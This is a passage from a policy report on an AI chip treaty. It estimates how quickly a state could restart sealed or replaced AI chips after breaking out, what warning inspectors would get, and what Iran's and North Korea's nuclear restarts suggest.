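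The state could also use the chips to run AI systems that do research. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in late 2026. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, its chips run at 10% utilisation, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about a million agents at once (own calculation). The real number could easily be several times lower, because this estimate leaves out memory limits and the extra computation needed to read long documents. But even 100,000 agents would be a large research staff, and they could start by fixing the software for the rest of the cluster.

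None of these uses needs a single very large training run. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues find, the link between a model's capabilities and the compute in its main training run has weakened. The total compute available to a state is therefore a better, though still rough, guide to what it could achieve than the size of its largest run.

### Which conclusions survive a twofold error

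Measuring restart times matters most for estimating compute in the first few months, while the number of chips and how well they run matter more over the whole year. Doubling the slow restart time for racks left in place would cut the three-month total from 9 × 10^26 FLOP to about 0.3 × 10^26, but the twelve-month total only from 104 × 10^26 to 82 × 10^26. Halving utilisation would halve both totals.

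Some conclusions are safe even if every input is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction:

- **The 10^24 limit offers almost no delay once a large block is running.** With half the chips, half the peak speed and half the utilisation, a stock of a million would still pass it in under six hours, and a stock of 100,000 in a little over two days.
- **A million chips left in their racks are enough for a Grok 4-sized run within a year.** With the same three errors and twice the slow restart time, the state would still do about 10^27 FLOP, or two such runs.
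- **Idle factories yield nothing in the first three months.** Halving the six-month estimate for the first block would bring it only to the end of that period, and wafers alone usually spend about three months in the fab.

The finding that China could do more computing in the first year with sealed chips than after their destruction is fairly robust. Errors in peak speed and utilisation cancel out because they affect both routes alike. Even if Huawei made chips at twice the fastest rate assumed, China would do less computing in the year by replacing destroyed chips than with a slow restart of sealed ones. If that restart also took twice as long, replacing destroyed chips would yield more.

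Two other conclusions depend heavily on uncertain inputs. For the United States, a twofold error in either restart or replacement time could change whether warehouse storage or destruction ranks higher, so the table is not a basis for preferring either. 100,000 chips also may not be enough to match Grok 4's training compute within a year, because even the fastest route would fall short at Beam's real utilisation of 13%.

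### Why the date of the first training run can mislead

The last table shows when a state with a reference stock of a million chips would pass 10^24 FLOP and when its total would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation).

| Route | Passes 10^24 FLOP | Matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, racks switched off in place | 1 to 6 weeks | 4 to 11 weeks |
| Sealed, racks or servers in a warehouse | 4 weeks to 3 months | 2 to 5 months |
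| Destroyed, factories running: United States and allies | 4 weeks to 3 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Destroyed, factories running: China alone | 3 to 3.5 months | 8 to 12 months |
| Destroyed, factories idle: United States and allies | 6 months or more | 7 months or more |

The right-hand column assumes that new chips can join a run that has already started. Reflection did something like this on a smaller scale, changing the size of its reinforcement learning cluster during training without losing progress.

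The date of the first illegal run is a poor predictor of how many chips will follow. Slow warehouse storage and replacing destroyed chips with Chinese-made ones both produce a first run after about three months. The warehouse route then takes two more months to reach a total the size of Grok 4's training compute, while China's factories take five to nine more.

That date may also come sooner than the table suggests, because a state could probably get 10,000 chips running well before the rest of the first 100,000, and those 10,000 could pass the limit within days. Negotiators therefore need to know how fast a state can restart its first few thousand chips to enforce the 10^24 limit, though for runs on Grok 4's scale, the time needed to restart the other 900,000 matters more.

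## How much warning other states would have

A state that left its sealed racks in place could match Grok 4's training run between 4 and 11 weeks after breaking the seals. In that time, other governments would have to notice the breach, confirm it, choose a response and carry it out. They would usually have longer if the state had destroyed its chips, but the early signs would be harder to interpret.

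### Signs of a restart

Inspectors know where sealed chips are, so they can watch a small number of buildings closely. A seal shows whether someone has opened a door, container or rack. Cameras record who goes in, and sensors can detect electricity use or heat in a hall where the chips should be off. Inspectors can learn of a breach the same day if this equipment reports remotely, but they may not find out until their next visit if they have to check the seals in person.

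The IAEA already works this way. It has over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to a statement that Scher and colleagues quote. If the reference stock were GB300s, sealing each rack would take about 5,500 seals, roughly a quarter of the agency's total (own calculation). Sealing 125,000 H100 servers individually would take over five times as many seals as the agency has, so inspectors would probably seal rooms or shipping containers instead.

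Some alarms will be false. If 1% of those 5,500 seals broke by accident each year, which is a guess, inspectors would have to investigate about one a week (own calculation). A state that was breaking out could also claim that the first broken seal was an accident. Inspectors therefore need to be able to reach the site within a day or two.

Chips stored in a warehouse would also have to be moved before use, and more than a thousand truckloads of servers would be hard for other states to miss. If the racks were sealed in place, there would be no shipments to detect, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on the monitoring equipment at the site.

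### Signs of a rebuild

Scher and colleagues call developing the ability to make chips "a lengthy and conspicuous process". A state that already has working factories still has to order memory, book packaging lines and find somewhere to put the finished chips months before it can use them. If the factories have been idle, reopening them gives other states further signs.

Few companies can fill these orders, so a large order would be hard to hide from the governments of Taiwan and South Korea. Other states would get less warning if those governments were helping with the breakout, or if China were buying from its own suppliers.

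A broken seal is itself a breach, unless it broke by accident. A state replacing destroyed chips might place an unusual order for memory, which is not itself a breach, and a factory that switches from phone chips to AI chips looks the same from outside. Other governments might therefore get months of warning but spend much of that time arguing about what the orders meant.

Both routes also require researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under their draft treaty, inspectors could interview these researchers and track where they work. If a hundred of them suddenly took government jobs they couldn't discuss, that might be the earliest sign of a breakout.

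### How well outsiders have found data centres

Satellites are best at tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearly complete only in August. At xAI's Colossus 1, photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for 15.

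The same study finds that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to discovering unknown data centres or following activity in finished ones, since little changes outside once a site is running. This is a problem for detecting a restart, which may need no construction. Infrared images can help by showing whether a building gives off heat.

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images, but it usually learns where to look from news reports, company announcements and permits. When it launched its database in November 2025, the sites it listed held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. The figure was 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% on 3 December, though the latest estimate could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. So after a year of work, researchers who can read American permits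 and buy satellite images have probably located about half of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies should do better, but they would also be looking for sites that someone was trying to hide.

Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report a test of a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They explain this mainly by the cooling equipment:

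| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single piece of open research, so a determined agency might find smaller sites. But even large sites can escape notice. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

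Electricity records have similar limits. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws a steady 10 megawatts, but so do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can now spread training across many sites. A state could also generate its own power. In a later version, they put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of some aircraft carriers' reactors. The reference stock needs more than a gigawatt, so hiding all of it would be far harder.

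Sales records cover more chips than satellite images do, but they are less specific about location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 to the companies that owned them, though inspectors would still need to find out which buildings the chips are in. Baker and colleagues suggest also collecting records from the firms that supply data centres with other specialised equipment, which could reveal a site even if there were no record of its chips.

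### Preparing before anyone touches the seals

A state can shorten the warning by making lawful preparations before it breaks the seals. The owners of permitted data centres could add cooling and spare network equipment and describe the work as ordinary maintenance. Once the seals were broken, the state would only have to install the chips, or it could also stop the permitted work and use the machines already there.

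Other governments would see little of a breakout from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that, without cooperation, states can observe the broad shape of each other's activities, including investment in computing and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing. Even the number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of the power available to a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. A site that appeared to have room for a million H100-equivalents could therefore have room for 1.4 million (own calculation), enough for a large part of a sealed stock.

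Inspectors inside the building can learn much more by comparing its power and cooling capacity with the number of chips the owner has declared, and asking about any large surplus. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking buildings against their designs, to make sure nobody has added hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

A treaty could also limit how much spare capacity an owner may keep. Without such a limit, other governments might recognise preparations for a breakout long before the seals broke, but have no grounds to object or right to respond until then.

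### From the first sign to a response

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation isn't good enough, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Confirming a suspicion would therefore take about a week if everyone used the time allowed and the council decided at once.

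The council might not reach a decision, because it acts only by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If intelligence agencies listed 200 suspicious buildings in one country, inspectors would need ten years to visit them all (own calculation).

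The draft therefore also lets the United States and China reach a conclusion on their own, since each runs its own verification effort and receives everything the treaty's technical body learns. If a government has credible evidence that someone is trying to build a superintelligence, it may take "protective actions" without the council's approval. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. Except in an emergency, governments are supposed to try measures such as sanctions and visa bans first.

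The political decision is the hardest part to estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open how states should respond. A president choosing between bombing a nuclear power's data centre and letting it finish training a model may well ask for another week of intelligence. The government might also want to consult allies and protect its own data centres from retaliation. But governments could agree on their responses in advance, which is an aim of Plan A.

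### Open and secret breakouts compared

If other governments take a week to confirm a breach, three weeks to choose a response and two weeks to carry it out, the response comes six weeks after detection. If the breakout is open and needs no confirming, it comes after five. These durations are guesses, and the two weeks assume a fast response, such as sabotage or a strike.

In an open breakout with sealed racks, the government expels the inspectors, breaks the seals and announces that it has left the treaty. Other states know that day, and their response arrives in week five. A well-prepared state would have matched Grok 4's training run a week before the response. A state that needed 11 weeks would be less than halfway through its schedule when the response arrived.

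In a secret breakout, the state prepares its data halls lawfully and the remote monitoring fails to raise an alarm. Inspectors discover the missing seals on their next monthly visit, which in the worst case is four weeks after the breach. The response then arrives in week ten, by which time any restart except a slow one would be finished. A working remote alarm would allow the response to come up to four weeks earlier.

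Suppose China has destroyed its chips and openly orders Huawei to replace them. The response arrives in week five, about two months before the first replacement chips start running. If China instead diverts the chips in secret and inspectors take three months to notice, the response arrives after about four and a half months. By then China has some chips running but is still at least three and a half months from matching Grok 4. A secret project would probably be slower than this, because it could divert only part of the factory's output.

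The table applies the same assumptions to each route for the reference stock. In a secret breakout, inspectors take four weeks to discover that sealed chips are missing and three months to discover a rebuild (own calculation).

| Route | Time to match Grok 4 | Response to an open breakout | Response to a secret breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, racks switched off in place | 4 to 11 weeks | 1 week late to 6 weeks early | 6 weeks late to 1 week early |
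| Sealed, racks or servers in a warehouse | 9 to 22 weeks | 4 to 17 weeks early | 1 week late to 12 weeks early |
| Destroyed, factories running: United States and allies | 9 to 22 weeks | 4 to 17 weeks early | 10 weeks late to 3 weeks early |
| Destroyed, factories running: China alone | 35 to 52 weeks | 30 to 47 weeks early | 16 to 33 weeks early |
| Destroyed, factories idle: United States and allies | 30 weeks or more | 25 weeks or more early | 11 weeks or more early |

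The third row probably makes a secret American rebuild look too easy. The reference stock is about a quarter of the world's monthly output, and someone would presumably notice that many chips going missing. If inspectors discovered the diversion after four weeks, the third row would match the row for warehouse storage.

The choice of response matters as much as the speed of detection. Sanctions that took six months to hurt would be in time only for open breakouts in the last two rows, and in the last row perhaps with just a week to spare. But if governments had chosen a response in advance and needed only three days to approve it, they could stop even the fastest open restart about a week and a half before it matched Grok 4 (own calculation).

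None of this does much to keep a state under the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft, because a state with its racks in place would usually exceed the limit before other states responded. A late response could still prevent larger training runs.

### Giving notice

MIRI's draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before it withdraws, while Finke recommends four months. Both figures are within the normal range for international agreements. Scher and colleagues cite notice periods of 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year for the Outer Space Treaty. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements, so most require longer notice.

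Finke's four-month notice period is based on data centre construction times, but a member with sealed racks and a powered hall has nothing to build. If it waited out the four months and then broke the seals, it would match Grok 4 about five to six and a half months after giving notice (own calculation). Other governments would have plenty of warning, and could give notice on the same day and restart at the same time.

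A state in a hurry might not wait for the notice period to end. If it gave notice and broke the seals the same day, it could match Grok 4 well before four months had passed. Twelve months would be long enough for almost any route, including China replacing destroyed chips with its factories still running. Finke assumes that great powers would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations, but a state that has decided to break out may not care much about its reputation.

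A state's obligations during the notice period therefore matter more than its length. Under MIRI's draft, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or let inspectors see them permanently disabled. At 50 truckloads a day, inspectors could remove the reference stock's H100 servers in 25 days, plus the time needed to unplug them (own calculation), so four months would be enough. A 12-month notice period without the handover would mainly give the departing state more time to prepare.

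It is hard to imagine a great power leaving a treaty because its supreme interests are at stake and then giving up its chips. But other governments would learn something from a refusal. If the draft required the handover to begin within, say, two weeks, they would know by then whether they were dealing with an orderly withdrawal or a breakout.

### Chips that nobody declared

Neither sealing nor destruction covers chips that a state never declared. The state can switch them on without breaking a seal or ordering new ones from a factory, so other governments may get no warning until someone discloses the chips or an inspector happens to find them.

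Koopmanschap and Barten use sales records to set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to particular companies, though it attributed 1.1 million of them to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, as many as in the reference stock. These chips probably have many owners, so a single hidden cluster is likely to be much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them.

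*AI 2040* gives a median estimate that a capable secret Chinese project would divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. At the end of 2026, that would be about 260,000 H100-equivalents, which could match Grok 4 in about eight weeks of computing. That is about 5% of China's stock, the same as the error Greenblatt expects in intelligence agencies' counts (own calculations, using a world stock of 52 million H100-equivalents and China's 10% share of deliveries). The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by 2029, and 0.5% of that would be one million.

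The AI Futures Project expects a secret AI project to progress slowly, because it would have much less computing power than developers working in the open. This is less reassuring if algorithms improve. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter points out that if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, the American and Chinese governments could each run it in secret on whatever chips they had hidden.

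A state could try to hide chips under the sea or in mines. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible, but only in demanding conditions. Other governments would be most likely to notice during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Underwater microphones and drones might still find the machines after installation. Chips would be easier to hide in mines because technicians could walk in to repair them.

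A small hidden cluster would have to stay secret for longer than a large one. With 10,000 chips, a state would need four years to match Grok 4, and its technicians, suppliers and officials would have to keep quiet throughout. If other governments had a 2% chance of discovering the cluster each month, they would have a 62% chance of discovering it within the four years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only five months, but it would be easier to spot. If the monthly chance of discovery were 10%, the chance over the five months would be 41% (own calculations; the monthly chances are guesses).

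To encourage whistleblowers, MIRI's draft would offer them asylum and anonymous ways to report, and would cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, but they don't give a detection rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the treaty tracks every new chip from the factory, inspectors only have to find the chips that states hid before joining. Those chips would gradually wear out, and someone could report them in any year that they stayed hidden. The danger is greatest just after the treaty begins, when a state could be running a hidden cluster before inspectors have finished counting the declared chips.

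## What happened when sealed nuclear equipment was restarted

No state has sealed a large stock of AI chips and then restarted it. The nearest precedents are Iran and North Korea, which both shut down nuclear equipment under inspection and later broke the limits they had accepted. They kept some equipment intact and destroyed some, which allows a rough comparison between storage and destruction.

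### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Engineers connect them in groups of about 170, called cascades. The 2015 deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, its oldest model. Iran removed more than 13,000 other centrifuges, about two thirds of its total, and stored them under continuous IAEA monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that Iran took about 147 IR-1s a day out of a hall at Natanz, 4,112 in all, and stored them in another hall at the same site.

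Negotiators had considered leaving the centrifuges where they stood and disconnecting the pipes. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, was glad that they dropped this idea, because Iran could have reconnected the machines fairly quickly (*Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, 2015). Their choice resembles the one between switching off AI racks in place and moving them to a warehouse.

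Critics of the Obama administration's 12-month breakout estimate argued that Iran could shorten the time by reinstalling the stored centrifuges. The table shows how far the estimates differed.

| Estimate by | Assumption about the stored centrifuges | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Obama administration | Reinstalling all of them would take 2 to 3 years | 12 months |
| David Albright | Iran reinstalls two cascades of IR-1s a month | 9 to 10 months |
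| David Albright | Same rate, but starting with the newer IR-2m model | 6 to 7 months |
| Olli Heinonen | Iran could reinstall all of them in 45 days | 3 months or less once they are running |
| Alan Kuperman | Iran reinstalls its IR-2ms in the first two months | 3 months |

The administration's assumption comes from Senate testimony by the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz. Albright (2015) cites the testimony in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* alongside his own calculations, which show that a small number of good machines can matter more than a large number of old ones. Iran had only about 1,000 IR-2ms in storage, but in his calculations reinstalling them first saved it about three months.

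Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, had the shortest estimate, three months, but most of the reduction from the official 12 months didn't come from stored centrifuges. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, he cut the estimate to six months by assuming a bomb that needs half as much uranium, then to four by assuming that Iran would use some of its uranium enriched to 20 percent. Reinstalling centrifuges removed only the last month. Graham Allison and Gary Samore had argued in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* that reassembly would take "weeks or even months" and that inspectors would catch Iran immediately. Kuperman replied that he had assumed an open breakout, so getting caught didn't matter.

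Iran's record of installing centrifuges supported the official view at the time. According to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 more in the following year. At the faster rate, reinstalling 13,000 would take a little over two years (own calculation). Rushing the work is also risky, because badly installed centrifuges tend to break.

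The 45-day figure came from Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, who said in 2016 that Iran could restore its old enrichment capacity in that time. Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, went further in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. He thought it plausible that Iran could reinstall all the dismantled machines in 45 days, since it had experienced staff and had kept the pipes, cooling systems and electronics. That seems too fast, because Iran would have had to install about 250 centrifuges a day at Natanz, a higher rate than it had managed when removing them. Salehi's claim required about 90 a day, which is still over five times Iran's average installation rate in its best year (own calculations).

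### What Iran did after 2018

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. In *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019), JINSA, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, predicted that reinstalling the stored centrifuges would be Iran's most likely way to cut its breakout time quickly. Iran reinstalled some of them but never tried to reinstall the whole stock at once. It also built newer models and accumulated enriched uranium.

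*Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by February 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) estimated that it could have been as short as one month by September 2021, and a year later the institute put it at zero. These figures can't settle the 2015 argument, because nobody can separate the effect of the stored centrifuges from that of the new machines and the uranium.

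But Iran's later work shows that it could install centrifuges faster than Western governments had assumed. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* puts the rate at nearly six cascades a month, while Moniz's estimate implied two or three. At six a month, Iran could have reinstalled all 13,000 machines in about 13 months instead of two to three years (own calculation). So the official estimate was probably two or three times too long, and the Iranian claim of 45 days was much too short. Estimates of restart time for AI chips also rest on past installation rates and could easily be wrong by as much.

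Albright would have preferred to destroy the surplus centrifuges. But Brookings argues that Iran would then have demanded the right to make new ones to replace those that wore out, and that a legal production line would have made a secret one harder to detect. Under the deal, Iran had to take replacements from the stored machines first.

The same argument applies to a chip treaty that allows some data centres to keep running. Their chips will fail, and if the owners can't draw on a sealed stock, somebody has to keep a factory open to make replacements. If 8% of working chips needed replacing each year, the high end of the range calculated from Meta's failures, a sealed reserve of one million could supply a permitted fleet of the same size for about 12 years, ignoring decay in storage (own calculation). The parties could close the AI chip production lines in the meantime. This is one of the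 better arguments for sealing chips, but it only requires keeping as many as the permitted data centres will use up.

The 2015 deal also required Iran to remove and destroy the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. JINSA's 2019 report cites common estimates that Iran would need several years to bring the reactor into operation, compared with months to reinstall a useful number of centrifuges. Destruction therefore seems to have delayed Iran longer than storage did. But Arak was unfinished in 2015, so Iran would have spent part of those years finishing the reactor rather than replacing what it had destroyed.

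### After the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. In an early assessment that was leaked, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years, and the CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. The agencies may have been estimating different things, since a state that still has its enriched uranium might make material for a bomb in a small new plant long before it has rebuilt the old ones.

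A second campaign of strikes followed in 2026. In October 2026, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities in the 16 months since June 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The longer estimates were about what Iran could do, so the lack of visible repairs doesn't show that they were right. Iran may have decided that there was no point in repairing buildings that its enemies would bomb again.

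Iran may also be working at another site. It declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started then. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

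Most of the enriched uranium probably survived. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 more at Fordow. Iran keeps most of the uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment.

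This is a reason not to rely on bombing AI chips as a substitute for destroying them by agreement. Inspectors can count the chips that go into a shredder. After an air strike, the owner has strong reasons to keep inspectors out, and other governments may not know for years how many chips survived under the rubble or were moved beforehand.

### The Yongbyon reactor, sealed and restarted

North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon is the clearest example of a sealed facility being restarted. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its small plutonium-producing reactor and the plants that made the reactor's fuel and extracted plutonium from the used rods. Inspectors monitored the facilities with seals and cameras for eight years.

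On 12 December 2002, North Korea told the IAEA that it would lift the freeze the next day. In its letter, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Letter from the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003), the government blamed the United States for stopping the promised fuel oil. North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December (IAEA, 2002). Within five days, technicians had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). The government ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

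The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea had said it would need one to two months to restart the reactor. The reactor seems to have been running by 27 February 2003, when the US State Department condemned the decision to restart it. That is 68 days after North Korea cut the seals (own calculation). Its staff were evidently able to fix any problems caused by eight years of storage within about ten weeks.

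### Disabled, demolished and restarted again

In 2007 North Korea agreed to go further. It shut the reactor down in July and started disabling the complex that autumn, with about four steps planned for each of the three main facilities. On 27 June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, later called the demolition "symbolic" in slides published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022). Before the demolition, he had estimated that North Korea would need six to 18 months to resume its old rate of production, depending on how far the disabling went (Kim, 2008, *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation*).

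North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009. By June it said it had extracted plutonium from more than a third of its used fuel rods. But according to an analysis published by the Belfer Center, air samples and satellite images suggested the plant wasn't running. After the inspectors left, outsiders couldn't agree on whether a known building was in use.

The government left the reactor itself alone until April 2013, when it announced a restart. 38 North's *Satellite Images Show New Construction at North Korea’s Plutonium Production Reactor* (2013) estimated that rebuilding the cooling tower could take six months. Instead of rebuilding it, workers connected the old reactor to a pump house built for a new one nearby, and had essentially finished by June. Satellites photographed steam on 31 August, and 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*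 (2014) dates the restart to that month.

The restart therefore took about five months from the announcement, slightly less than the six-month minimum Hecker had given that spring. The evidence is imperfect, since the Institute for Science and International Security's *Increased Activity at the Yongbyon Nuclear Site* notes that images from November and December 2013 showed no such steam. But the reactor certainly ran in later years, and was still operating in November 2025.

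More than four years passed between the last inspectors' departure and the restart, but this is a poor measure of the work involved, since North Korea spent most of that time not trying. If it worked equally hard in 2003 and 2013, disabling the reactor and demolishing its cooling tower together added about three months to the restart (own calculation). Some of that time may have gone on other problems, such as the reactor's age.

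In 2013, analysts saw the supply of fresh fuel rods, rather than cooling, as the main obstacle to restarting the reactor. North Korea had about 12,000 unused rods made for a larger reactor that it never finished, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Did North Korea secretly restart work on disabled nuclear reactor* says the country could have adapted them. The cooling tower was the most visible part of the reactor but one of the easiest to do without. Negotiators who want to slow a restart should destroy whatever is hardest to replace or improvise, even if its destruction is less visible.

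### What carries over to AI chips

Natanz, the intact site, is the most useful parallel. Albright objected that the 2015 deal left some of the equipment for feeding and withdrawing uranium gas in the hall there, which would have given Iran a head start. Power and cooling equipment left in an empty data centre would give a state with sealed chips a similar head start. Removing it should add a lot of time, but Yongbyon suggests that a determined government can find a shortcut, which might be piping in river water or using the chillers of a web-hosting centre next door. The upper estimates for a building without power or cooling come from commercial projects and are therefore probably too long for a state in a hurry.

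Trained staff also shortened these restarts. North Korea's operators knew their reactor, and Iran had already installed over 20,000 centrifuges. Chip owners would have an advantage, because their technicians could stay in practice at permitted data centres while the sealed chips sat in a warehouse.

A country can prepare to use sealed nuclear material, like sealed chips, before anyone touches a seal. Albright's June 2015 testimony describes Iraq's 1990 plan to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq secretly installed the equipment in four months and would have needed about one more month for testing and five to recover the uranium. It could therefore leave the safeguarded fuel untouched until half of the work was done. The Gulf War stopped the project at the testing stage.

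North Korea gave nine days' notice before breaking the seals at Yongbyon, and inspectors were still in the country when it did, so detection was immediate. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called it "nuclear brinkmanship", and the agency's board took up the matter on 6 January. Other governments then had seven weeks before the reactor appears to have been running, but they didn't stop it. This makes the earlier schedule for open breakouts, which assumes a response in week five, look optimistic.

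Breaking a seal can also be a bargaining move. North Korea wanted its oil and a better relationship with Washington, and according to Hecker's slides, the Bush administration came to the negotiating table after the first nuclear test in October 2006. Governments that have seen a rival break seals to get attention may spend the first weeks after a new breach negotiating. With chips, those weeks could be enough to finish a training run, since racks left in place could match Grok 4's run in 4 to 11 weeks. For comparison, JINSA (2022) thought that any Iranian breakout time below two months could make it hard for the United States and its partners to detect and respond.

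### What does not carry over

A restarted reactor takes a long time to produce plutonium for a bomb. Yongbyon's could make about six kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, and the Institute for Science and International Security expected North Korea to leave the fuel inside for two to three years before extracting any plutonium. By contrast, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within hours. Diplomats had years to respond after North Korea restarted its reactor, but they might have no time to respond after a restart of stockpiled chips.

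When North Korea cut the seals at Yongbyon in 2002, a storage pond there held about 8,000 used fuel rods that already contained plutonium. The rods resemble a trained model that a state has kept on a hard drive, because most of the slow work was done before the breakout began.

Chips are also made by the million, and the world's chipmakers could replace the reference stock in about a week. North Korea had one such reactor and no factory making more. Destroying a reactor can therefore add years of delay even if the rest of the country's industry survives.

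A reactor has to be nearly complete before it works, but a state can begin training with a small fraction of its chips while technicians install the rest. Satellites could keep watching the Yongbyon reactor after the inspectors left because everyone knew where it was and its steam and hot water were visible from above. A state can truck its servers to any building with enough electricity, so losing inspectors would matter even more for chips than for a reactor.

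### Why these cases cannot give a rate

North Korea's sealing agreements of 1994 and 2007 and Iran's of 2015 all failed, but three cases are too few to show that such agreements always fail. Even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as low as 37% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). They also aren't a random sample. People study these agreements because they broke down, two of the three involve the same government, and equipment that stays sealed for good has no restart time to record.

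Restart times are even scarcer. The figures of ten weeks and five months both come from a single reactor, and the second depends on when one starts counting. Iran never tried to bring all its stored centrifuges back into use at once, so its case provides an installation rate but no restart time. Averaging these numbers would not give a sensible forecast for a million chips. A trial with a few thousand real chips would be a much better guide to how long the work takes, though it couldn't show how other governments would react if someone broke the seals outside a trial.

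## What changes if breakout happens more than once

North Korea sealed its Yongbyon reactor twice and restarted it twice. A state could do the same with chips. It could break the seals, train models for some months, then give in to sanctions or threats and rejoin the agreement. A few years later, perhaps under a new government, it could break out again.

### What a state keeps from the first attempt

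A second restart would probably be faster than the first. Unless inspectors strip the site, the state still has a hall with power and cooling, and most of the network it installed the first time. Its technicians have done the job once and know which servers were unreliable. Nobody has measured how much time this experience saves.

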